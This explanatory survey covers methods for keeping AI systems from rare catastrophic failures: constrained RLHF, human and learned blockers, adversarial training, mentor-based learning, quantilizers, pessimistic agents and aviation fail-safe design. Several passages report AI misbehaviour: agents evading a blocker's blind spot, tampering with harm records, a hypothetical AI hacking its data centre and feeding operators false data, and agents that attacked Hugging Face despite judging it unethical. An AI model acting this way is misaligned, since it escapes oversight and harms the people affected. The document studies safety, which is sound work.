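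In the formal problem, an agent goes through a series of episodes, such as car journeys, and earns a reward between 0 and 1 for each. During training, developers can consult an "oracle", perhaps a human inspector, who reads the record of an episode and judges whether it was catastrophic. They can show the oracle invented episodes as well as real ones, so training can start before the car has driven anywhere. In real use, there is no time to ask the oracle, and a single catastrophe counts as complete failure.

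The agent's goal is to earn as much reward as the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) that never takes a catastrophic action. This is less demanding than earning the highest possible reward, since a car that sometimes took a deadly shortcut might arrive sooner on average.

With unlimited computing power, developers could solve the problem by simulating the agent in every possible situation, adding each catastrophe to the training data with a reward of −1, retraining the agent, and repeating until they found no more. But even if a journey had only 100 moments at which one of two things could happen, there would be more than 10³⁰ possible journeys to check. Christiano therefore suggested adversarial training, in which a second AI system is rewarded for each situation it finds that makes the first one fail catastrophically, though he did not expect this to be enough by itself.

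The oracle also needs to know enough to recognise a disaster that looks harmless. An inspector can recognise a car crash, but a more capable system might, for example, make a small change to a program that disables an alarm months later. Christiano proposes using a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system it judges. This shifts much of the problem to building a trustworthy oracle.

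Another objection is that some disasters are unavoidable. If a child runs in front of a car that has no time to stop, no policy could prevent the collision. An oracle that labelled every death a catastrophe would therefore make the problem unsolvable. Christiano's definition partly addresses this by counting an episode only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation we could reasonably expect it to handle. But the oracle must then determine what the agent could have known, which is much harder than detecting a death.

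### Limits on average cost

A common way to make reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) safer is the constrained Markov decision process, which gives the agent a reward to maximise and a separate cost to keep below a limit. (A Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities that an action leads to each new state.)

Safe RLHF applies this idea to chatbots. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. One learned scorer estimates an answer's helpfulness and another estimates its harmfulness. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, developers maximise the average helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score at or below a limit, d. During training, they subtract λ × (harm − d) from the reward and adjust λ, the penalty's weight,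 to keep the model within the limit.

This suits costs that are frequent and matter mainly in total, such as a delivery robot's battery use. After a few hundred trips, engineers know the average well, and one wasteful trip does no lasting damage. But if the robot has a fatal collision once in a million trips, it would probably make hundreds of thousands of trips before the first one, and its measured cost from collisions would be zero until then.

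*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a limit on average cost also lets good answers offset bad ones. In Safe RLHF, a harmless answer can have a negative cost. If ordinary answers score −1 and a severely harmful one scores 10, a limit of 0 permits one severely harmful answer for every ten ordinary ones.

Developers could instead require every possible answer to stay within the limit. But according to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), this is hard to do with neural networks, so earlier researchers limited only the average.

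### Why agents repeat their worst mistakes

Even a huge penalty may not teach an agent to avoid repeating a disaster. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) showed why in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They built a simple game in which a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands but dies if it goes over the edge. The best strategy is to climb to a certain point and then turn back.

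They trained an agent on this game with a deep Q-network, a standard method that uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will bring. The agent soon learned to avoid the edge. But as it improved, falls became so rare in its training data that the network forgot them, and the agent went back to always climbing and fell again. Researchers call this "catastrophic forgetting", where "catastrophic" refers to how much the network forgets, not to the resulting harm.

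Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the "fear model", which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. They trained it on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states and never deleted the dangerous ones. The agent lost reward in proportion to the fear model's estimate, which encouraged it to turn back before a catastrophe occurred.

In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Results on Atari games were mixed. In Asteroids, the agent scored more points and died less often. In Seaquest, it scored more points but died about as often as before, perhaps because it had found a way to trade lives for points.

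The number of steps also mattered. In a game about balancing a pole on a cart, some fear models warned only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole.

Lipton and colleagues also proved that an agent with an accurate fear model loses little reward, but only if the best policy rarely takes it near danger. That assumption is reasonable for a delivery robot but not for a firefighting robot. The agent must also experience some catastrophes before the fear model can learn to predict them, which is acceptable in a video game but not in a real car.

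### Blocking dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid even those first catastrophes. A person watched an agent learn to play an Atari game, which the researchers slowed down so that the person could keep up. Whenever the agent attempted a catastrophic move, the person blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for the attempt. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a network called the Blocker to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the agent from then on.

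The researchers chose a "catastrophe" for each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. The agents with oversight learned to play both games well without a single catastrophe, while those without it had more than 10,000 in each game.

For comparison, the researchers penalised catastrophes in other agents but did not block them. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain, yet the catastrophes never stopped. The cause was again forgetting. In one agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of choosing a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. Catastrophic moves fell from about 12 per 1,000 games to 3 when the researchers stopped the agent from learning any further, and to none when they also removed the randomness from its choices.

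The third game, Road Runner, was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but the agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating that level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data, which reduced deaths from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000. The agent still died, but 50 times less often than without oversight.

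The agent in these experiments could avoid every catastrophe at the last moment, so the person needed no skill at the game. A plant operator, by contrast, may have to act hours before an explosion.

Human labour is the other problem, because the safer an agent already is, the longer people must watch it to collect the catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. Saunders and colleagues estimate this labour by multiplying the seconds a person needs to judge each move, the number of moves they must watch for each catastrophic one, and the number of catastrophic examples needed. For Pong, that was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. A trained agent attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 moves, so collecting the same 120 examples from one would have taken 110 days.

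Saunders and colleagues suggest that people could take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations and return when it enters a new one. This would work only if the system could reliably detect unfamiliar situations.

### Overestimating the danger

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) replaced the human supervisor with a "safety critic", a network designed to overestimate the probability that an action will lead to failure. The agent proposes actions until one has an estimate below a threshold. If none does after 100 tries, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

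The critic learns only from a signal that a failure has happened. Overestimating the risk of failure helps because the critic's estimates are least reliable for actions the agent has rarely tried. An estimate that is too low for one of those actions could cause an accident, while one that is too high only makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be.

The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and making a four-legged robot walk without falling. The method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, and the agents performed the tasks about as well or better. The researchers also proved an upper bound on the probability of failure at each stage of training.

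The main experiments allowed a failure in up to 3% of episodes. When the researchers set the limit to zero, quite a few failures still occurred early in training because the critic had not yet learned what was dangerous. A method like this can halve how often a simulated robot falls over, but it cannot train a system that must never fail.

### Searching for failures before use

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) carried out a project that Christiano had proposed. One language model continued short stories, and a second model, the filter, had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers counted each injury that got through as a "catastrophic" failure. The task was a convenient test because people can easily recognise an injury, though an injury in a story is very different from a real disaster.

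The researchers trained the filter on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter would miss. In the second, GPT-3 rephrased these examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers retrained the filter with the new examples.

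Contractors using the tool needed an average of 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13 for the original filter. Without the tool, they needed 44 minutes, up from 20.

On ordinary story excerpts, however, adversarial training made no measurable difference. The original and final filters each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Much of this reliability came from rejecting anything with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of containing an injury, which also meant rejecting about a quarter of harmless excerpts. Readers still liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, because the first model could write another continuation. A system that had to reject a quarter of a hospital's correct prescriptions would be much less useful.

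Redwood Research, which ran the project, later said its first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final filter gave it a 0.1% chance of containing an injury and would have let it through.

The group offers several explanations. The instructions encouraged contractors to make the filter's estimate as low as possible, so they mostly submitted borderline cases, and the filter had few blatant injuries of this kind to learn from. The researchers also retrained the filter too rarely, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. And the filter may have learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of the injuries. Similarly, a model trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary data misbehaved mainly when a request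 looked like the code.

Because of these mistakes, the project is weak evidence against adversarial training in general. Redwood Research also noted that a small model can miss an injury because it does not understand the sentence. The group is more worried about disasters that require skill, such as an AI system hacking the data centre it runs in and showing its operators false data. It expects those to be easier to train away, because a system capable of causing one should also be capable of choosing not to. The story experiment could not test this expectation about future systems.

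### Training on the worst answers

Recent work on language models again addresses the problem with averages. One alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), also common in finance, which averages only the worst share α of results, such as the worst 5%.

Suppose one model gives 95 answers worth +1 each and 5 worth −10 each, while another gives 100 answers worth +0.4 each. The first has the higher average, 0.45, but its worst 5% of answers average −10, compared with +0.4 for the second, so training on CVaR would favour the second.

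Chaudhary and colleagues applied this idea to RLHF in 2024, but their method needs a separate model for each value of α. Liu and colleagues trained a single model with an adjustable α, so a company could choose more caution for medical advice than for creative writing. It performed about as well as models that were each trained for a single value of α. Building α into the model's parameters also gave more reliable control than stating it in the prompt. The largest model they used was Llama-3.1-8B, which is very small by 2026 standards.

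Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, went further and considered the whole range of harmfulness, from a model's least harmful answers to its most harmful. They aimed to make the new model no more harmful than a reference model at any point in that range. In their experiments, the trained models gave less harmful answers than models trained with Safe RLHF, including on harmful requests unlike those in training, and were similarly helpful.

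The requirement Chittepu and colleagues used in training is weaker than that goal. It adds up the improvements over the reference model and ignores any part of the range where the new model is worse, so a large improvement in ordinary answers could hide that the very worst ones have become worse. They acknowledge that their measure does not by itself prove that the new model is better throughout. They can give more weight to the worst answers, which makes a hidden decline less likely but does not rule it out.

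All these methods give severe failures more weight, but they still depend on finding some. If a fatal answer occurs once in a million, it is only one in 50,000 of the worst 5% of answers, so training on that 5% will mostly correct less serious faults. A smaller α would focus training on more serious errors, but developers would have to generate far more answers to get enough examples.

The methods also depend on a scorer that can identify severe errors. In Wang's study, a manual check found that AI judges had overrated the severity of about a third of the errors they scored 2 out of 4. A scorer that instead rated a fatal mistake as minor would leave it out of the worst 5%.

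Both 2026 methods may well reduce harmful answers that are fairly common. Neither experiment shows that the training removes a failure as rare as one in a million, and both experiments concern text answers. An agent that takes thousands of actions on a computer can do harm through a sequence of steps that each look acceptable, and a method that scores one answer at a time would miss that harm.

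## Can an AI system stay cautious where it lacks knowledge?

In theory, an AI system can stay cautious in situations it does not understand if it has something trustworthy to fall back on. This might be a person it can ask, some ordinary actions that are nearly always safe, or a set of hypotheses that includes the truth. Researchers have proved safety guarantees that rely on each of these. The guarantees fail when the fallback is untrustworthy, and some apply only to idealised agents that would need impractical amounts of computing power.

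### Why trial and error fails

Most learning algorithms try every kind of action and see what works, which is a bad idea if some mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions and knows nothing about which is which. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out only by trying one, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

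Many theoretical guarantees avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some assume that every mistake is recoverable or that researchers can reset the agent, as in a video game. Others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position. By that standard, an agent that has caused a permanent catastrophe performs perfectly if all its remaining actions are equally bad.

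### Asking a mentor

An agent that cannot learn safely from its own mistakes needs another source of information. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell let the agent ask a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a medical AI system. The mentor stays available while the agent works, whereas Christiano's "learning with catastrophes" allows such questions only during training.

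At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts on its own or asks a mentor what to do. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does the same. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm. The agent never observes this probability, just as a driver who gets home safely does not learn how likely a crash was.

The agent's score is its probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps, which is the product of the probabilities at each step:

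μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor for help. As the number of steps grows, they want both the agent's total "regret" (the mentor's score minus its own) and the share of steps on which it asks for help to approach zero. Standard online learning requires only that the average loss per step approach zero, which would allow 1,000 disasters in a million steps.

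The agent must also be able to apply an answer to similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call "local generalization". If the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in another situation, x′, its probability of avoiding catastrophe may differ from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant. For example, if a doctor has said what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same action should be nearly as safe for a similar spot of 3.1 mm.

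### When occasional questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, an agent that asks its mentor for help on an ever-smaller share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They construct a world in which the mentor is perfectly safe but each answer reveals very little.

Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a risk of up to 1 in 20,000. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in the next.

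Suppose that the agent faces a million situations, spread evenly over the range, and asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it takes the risky action about 450,000 times, with an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000 each time. The agent therefore has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, while the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

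### When the agent can learn enough

The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent must start with a class of possible policies that includes the mentor's and is not too flexible.

One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Suppose the doctor orders a biopsy for every spot above a certain size, and the agent has to learn that size. The class of such rules has a VC dimension of 1, because none of them orders a biopsy for the smaller of two spots but not the larger. In the world with 10,000 sections, the VC dimension is 10,000, and in the proof it grows without limit.

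A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated in a small part of the range. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

The algorithm that Plaut and colleagues propose does two things:

- It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random moments, and reduces the weight of candidates that would have acted differently. The weights then determine how likely it is to follow each candidate.
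- Before it acts, it checks whether the mentor has taken the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. If not, it asks.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. The proof multiplies these limits to bound the total extra risk. If one number describes each situation, the agent makes roughly T^(1/3) mistakes, each with a risk of at most L/T^(2/3), so the total extra risk is about L/T^(1/3), ignoring constants and some slowly growing factors.

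With L equal to 1, that means the agent makes about 100 mistakes in a million steps, each with a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, for a total extra risk of about 1%. Over a billion steps, it makes about 1,000 mistakes, but each has a risk of at most 1 in a million, so the total falls to 0.1%. The total can fall because an agent that expects to run longer sets a stricter similarity check from the start. The share of steps on which it asks also falls, from about 10% to about 3%.

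The guarantee becomes much weaker when each situation takes many numbers to describe. With ten numbers, reducing the bound on how often the agent asks questions by a factor of ten takes 10⁴² times as many steps. The 2025 paper lowers this to 10²² times as many, which is still impractical. These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might learn much faster, but the theorem offers little reassurance about a system that reads images with thousands of pixels.

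The 2025 paper also covers agents that must earn rewards and avoid catastrophe when their actions can't be undone. It proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks questions less and less often. Both start from the same state and then act separately, so an agent that ends up in Hell no longer counts as a success.

Both results depend on the mentor. The agent becomes nearly as safe as the person it asks, so it may cause disasters if that person does. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a task if no mentor is almost always safe at it.

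They also depend on measuring similarity correctly. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, an agent that compares spots only by size will wrongly apply the advice for a 3 mm spot to one of 3.1 mm. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the cases would place these two spots far apart. The agent does not need the full description, but it must reliably detect unfamiliar cases, which they admit is "far from trivial". The Blocker that supervised an agent in the game Road Runner similarly failed to recognise the danger in one corner of the screen.

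### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", proposed in a 2016 workshop paper, does not need anyone to answer questions. Taylor was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do in the same situation and how likely each is. It ranks these actions by how well they should achieve its goal, then picks at random from the top share, q.

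Suppose the goal is to make money on the stock market, and one in 100,000 of the plans human traders come up with would crash the market. If a crash plan had the highest expected profit, a system that maximised profit would choose it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the most profitable tenth of plans. Even if every crash plan is in that tenth, the quantilizer has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing one.

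In general, a quantilizer chooses any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If nobody can have a cost below zero, it follows that:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the base distribution) / q

The limit is therefore 10 times the base cost for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's proof that quantilizing is the best of the strategies that limit cost in this way. The designer chooses q, and a smaller value makes the system more effective but also more dangerous.

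The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one in 50 human plans would crash the market, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might choose such a plan one time in five.

Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor of 1/q can apply at every step. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps, and at each step a person would take the harmful option one time in ten. That person would then complete the plan once in a million attempts. But if the harmful option is the most profitable at every step, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always takes it and so always completes the plan.

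Another worry is that a system with a modest goal might build a second system that maximises the goal. MIRI answers that a quantilizer would rarely do this if it were very unlikely under the base distribution. That seems right for a distribution based on ordinary office work, but perhaps not for one based on the work of AI researchers.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) studied what happens when the stated goal omits part of what the designer wants. The guarantee holds if the missing part is mostly harm, such as damage the score ignores. It fails if the missing part can also be an unlimited benefit, because a few demonstrations with huge hidden benefits could make the average look safe while others were disastrous. In that case, only simply imitating the demonstrations has a guarantee.

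Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward. An agent that maximised this score leaned until it fell over. In all three games, the quantilizers did better at the real task than the agents that maximised the score.

But the quantilizers seldom did better than plain imitation. In the hopping game, the most selective quantilizer hopped much better than the imitator, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse. One of those two was pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that a real quantilizer learns from a limited sample of demonstrations and copies them imperfectly, and the proof does not cover these errors.

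It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer from a more capable system. In a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one author called training a quantilizer an open problem.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that plans for the worst case it considers plausible. The agent has many "world-models", which are hypotheses about what its actions will lead to, and it updates the probability of each as it gathers evidence. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a chosen level, β. It then follows the policy π whose lowest expected reward V across these models ν is the highest:

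π = argmax over policies of (min over plausible ν of V(π, ν))

Suppose one model has a probability of 90% and another 8%. Plan A has an expected reward of 0.9 under the first model and 0 under the second, while Plan B has 0.6 under both. An agent that averaged over the models would choose Plan A. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent has to consider both models, because the first model's probability is below 95%. It chooses Plan B, because Plan B's lowest expected reward is 0.6 and Plan A's is 0.

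Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter also give it a mentor. The agent estimates how well the mentor might do, and lets the mentor act if this estimate beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case for every plan is zero reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of the agent deferring to the mentor approaches zero. They do not prove how long this takes.

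Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, even if nobody has described it to the agent. The proof works as follows:

1. Take any event, such as a reactor meltdown. Imagine a "doomsday" model that matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever.
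2. Until the event happens, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can make the doomsday model less probable relative to the true one.
3. The true model is unlikely to lose much of its probability. The chance that it ever falls to a tenth of its starting probability, for example, is at most one in ten.
4. If β is high enough, the doomsday model therefore stays among the plausible ones. Causing the event then has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

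The probability that the agent is never the first to cause the event is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the starting probability of the doomsday model. If w is 1 in 100,000, a β of 0.999999 guarantees a probability of at least 90%. Raising that guarantee to 99.9% requires a β of 0.99999999.

The guarantee holds only if one of the agent's models correctly describes the world. If none does, all the plausible models could wrongly agree that an action is safe. Cohen and Hutter can make this unlikely by including every model a computer could run, but no real computer could then do the calculations. They hope that practical approximations will keep some of the benefits.

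The same argument applies to good events. A very pessimistic agent would hesitate to be the first to use a new cure. Once an event has happened, even if the mentor caused it, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it again.

The mentor can also complete a harmful event. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, even though heads earns more. The agent learns to choose heads more often, until an observer is 99% sure that the choices are not fair. This always happens eventually, however pessimistic the agent is. The theorem still holds because it allows the mentor to make the final choice that convinces the observer. A mentor who is safe in ordinary situations might similarly complete a disaster after an agent has created the conditions for it.

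### Putting a limit on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use similar mathematics to check an agent's actions one at a time. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote could overrule that member, but a committee that acts on the most worrying forecast from any member can never underestimate the danger.

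Some theories fit the evidence much better than others, so Bengio and colleagues ignore the least plausible ones. They rank the theories by current probability and keep each theory that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. Suppose that a hospital's AI system is considering a new combination of drugs:

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of serious harm |
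|---|---|---|
| The drugs do not interact | 90% | 0.01% |
| They interact in a few patients | 9% | 2% |
| They interact in most patients | 1% | 60% |

The average predicted chance of harm is about 0.8%, so a rule that allowed anything below 1% would let the treatment go ahead. With α = 0.05, the system keeps the first two theories and uses the higher of their forecasts, 2%. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three and uses 60%. Both forecasts are above 1%, so the rule would block the treatment with either value of α.

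If α is less than δ times the starting probability of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm is never higher than the system's estimate. To be 90% sure of this, the true theory must have started with a probability above 5% if α = 0.005, or above 50% if α = 0.05. There is no guarantee if the true theory was not on the list.

If the observations are independent samples from an unchanging process, a simpler rule works once there is enough data. The system multiplies each theory's current probability by the chance of harm that theory predicts, then uses the forecast of the theory with the largest product. But an agent's actions usually affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent.

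Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game with ten possible actions. The agent earned rewards, but any reward above a certain limit caused an explosion and ended the game. The game imitates a business in which the most profitable choices are also the most dangerous.

With α near 0, the system blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked very little and the agent often died. At values in between, the system performed about as well as a rule that used the average forecast. The method therefore made the agent safer mainly by stopping it from doing much.

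The limit on acceptable risk also mattered. Even when the rule used the true probability of an explosion, which no real system could know, the agent died often if the rule allowed actions with up to a 10% risk. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of the game's 25 turns has a 93% chance of dying.

Before anyone could use this method to supervise a capable agent, they would have to define harm and have a computer estimate the probabilities of a vast number of theories. A neural network could approximate those probabilities, but the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

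The agent might also tamper with the records of harm. While the records are accurate, no evidence can distinguish the theory "harm occurred" from the theory "the system recorded harm". Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α will probably keep both theories on the list until the agent first tampers with the records. If the true theory counts tampering itself as harmful, the system can then try to block the tampering.

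### When doing nothing is also dangerous

A system that is in doubt can also abstain, meaning that it declines to act or answer. Abstaining was safe in Bengio and colleagues' game, which simply ended if the system rejected every action. It may not be safe in medicine, because doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in over a third of the NOHARM cases. A medical chatbot that abstains when unsure is safe only if the patient then gets help from someone else.

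Asking for help avoids this problem only if a person can answer in time. A doctor may have an hour to review a prescription, but a passenger in a self-driving car may have two seconds to look up and take the wheel. Handing over control at that point could be more dangerous than letting the car make its best guess.

A system also has to act on its doubts. In all these proposals, the designer builds the rule for asking or stopping into the algorithm, so the agent cannot ignore it. A language model has to learn such a rule in training and may not follow it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, went ahead even though they recognised that the attack was unethical. A guard outside the model could stop such an agent whether or not it had doubts.

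## Can the design around a model keep its errors from doing severe harm?

The design around a model can make many of its errors harmless if the designers foresaw the harm and the protections do not all fail for the same reason. Engineers have long assumed that unreliable parts will fail and designed the rest of the system to limit the effects. The National Academies recommend the same approach to machine learning because perception systems built with it "will never be perfect".

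### Assume that any part can fail

In aircraft certification, this approach is called fail-safe design. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* tells manufacturers of large aeroplanes to assume that any single component or connection will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. They must show that the failure would not be catastrophic, and should also consider what else could fail on the same flight.

The FAA makes exceptions only if the failure would be catastrophic solely in extremely rare conditions, or if it is physically implausible for the part to fail that way. A clean record is not grounds for an exception. In the 1988 version of its guidance, the FAA warned that experience without a failure "may be extensive, but it can never be enough".

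A single-fault rule protects people from bad estimates, such as AECL's for the Therac-25. It would have required AECL to assume that the computer would select the wrong energy, and then to show that something else would protect the patient.

The FAA lists eleven techniques for fail-safe design, and says that one of them alone is seldom enough. They fall into five groups:

- **Preventing failures:** high-quality parts with limited service lives, and proven reliability.
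- **Carrying on after a failure:** backups, and separation between parts so that one failure does not cause another.
- **Noticing and responding:** warnings, crew procedures, and parts that mechanics can check.
- **Limiting the damage:** designs that restrict how much harm a failure can do or steer it towards a less harmful result.
- **Allowing for surprises:** safety margins, and tolerance of mistakes in design, maintenance and operation.

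Backups help only if they fail independently. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If two pumps draw power from the same cable and stop when it breaks, that therefore counts as one failure.

A backup can also be broken without anyone knowing, which engineers call a latent failure. Suppose an aeroplane's main pump fails once in a million flight hours and its backup once in 10,000. If mechanics test the backup every 20 hours, it is out of order about 0.1% of the time, so the aeroplane loses both pumps about once in a billion hours. If they test it only every 2,000 hours, it is out of order almost 10% of the time, and the aeroplane loses both nearly 100 times as often.

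The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule now in force, covers cases where two failures could together be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that the combined probability of the hidden failures does not exceed 1 in 1,000 and that further protection is impractical.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, one false sensor reading could make software called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS adjusts how the aeroplane handles when its wings meet the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which ordered a redesign, explains that MCAS moves a surface on the tail so that pilots have to pull harder to raise the nose further. In normal flight, the aeroplane should never reach an angle at which MCAS activates.

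The MAX had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS acted on only one. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes how a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX in October 2018. On the next flight, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening, and the aeroplane reached Jakarta. It crashed the next day, 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in very similar circumstances, killing 157.

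When the FAA certified the MAX in 2017, it was still advising manufacturers, in guidance from 1988, that a single failure should not prevent a safe flight and landing. Yet according to the report by the House committee's Democratic staff, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The staff concluded that the regulatory system itself was flawed.

The report also blames faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. These assumptions may explain how a design can appear to comply with the single-fault rule while defeating its purpose. If engineers assume that the crew will recognise and correct the problem in time, their analysis will not count a false reading as catastrophic. The pilots were in effect the backup, and WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that Boeing had not installed an alert system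 that could have warned them.

The redesign does not try to make the sensors perfect. It limits what a false reading can do:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors | If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight |
| MCAS can activate only once each time the angle gets too steep | Nose-down commands cannot keep adding up |
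| MCAS can move the tail surface only so far | Pilots can always control the nose with the control column alone |
| The flight computers check their own commands and each other's | They detect and stop false commands |
| Pilots get a warning, new procedures and simulator training | They are more likely to recognise the problem |

If both sensors gave the same false reading, comparing them would reveal nothing, but the limits on MCAS would still apply.

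Several people who commented on the redesign, including families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims, had deeper objections to MCAS, including that it would not be available after a failure. The FAA replied that the MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS, so MCAS is allowed to switch off after a single fault, whereas a system that the aeroplane always needs must keep working. Similarly, an AI agent that tidies a database can stop at the first sign of trouble, but one that steers a car on a motorway has to keep steering until the car reaches somewhere safe.

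### Guards and safe operating regions

Nobody yet understands in detail how a large learned model works, so developers mostly have to test it from the outside. Bloomfield and Rushby think such tests provide very little confidence and recommend adding guards, which are simpler, separately checked components that block or override a complex system's unsafe outputs. Guards are most useful when an answer is hard to produce but easy to check.

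A guard often only has to keep the system inside a safe operating region. In a nuclear reactor, for example, it can monitor a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without a detailed model of the core. Engineers could therefore let a poorly understood AI system adjust a chemical process if shutting the process down was safe and a separate device did so whenever the pressure got too high.

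Guards are less useful when harm is hard to measure. A guard on a medical chatbot could compare a recommended dose with the maximum in a reference book. But most of the severe errors in the NOHARM tests were omissions, and blocking an incomplete answer does not give the patient the missing advice.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is still inside its safe region. The National Academies consider a car that is allowed to drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm which road the car is on, but detecting fog takes computer vision, which also makes mistakes. If the guard and the driving system both use computer vision, the same fog may cause both to fail.

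Protective equipment can create hazards too. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay. Engineers then have to consider how that system itself could fail. MCAS was also installed for safety, to meet a rule about handling.

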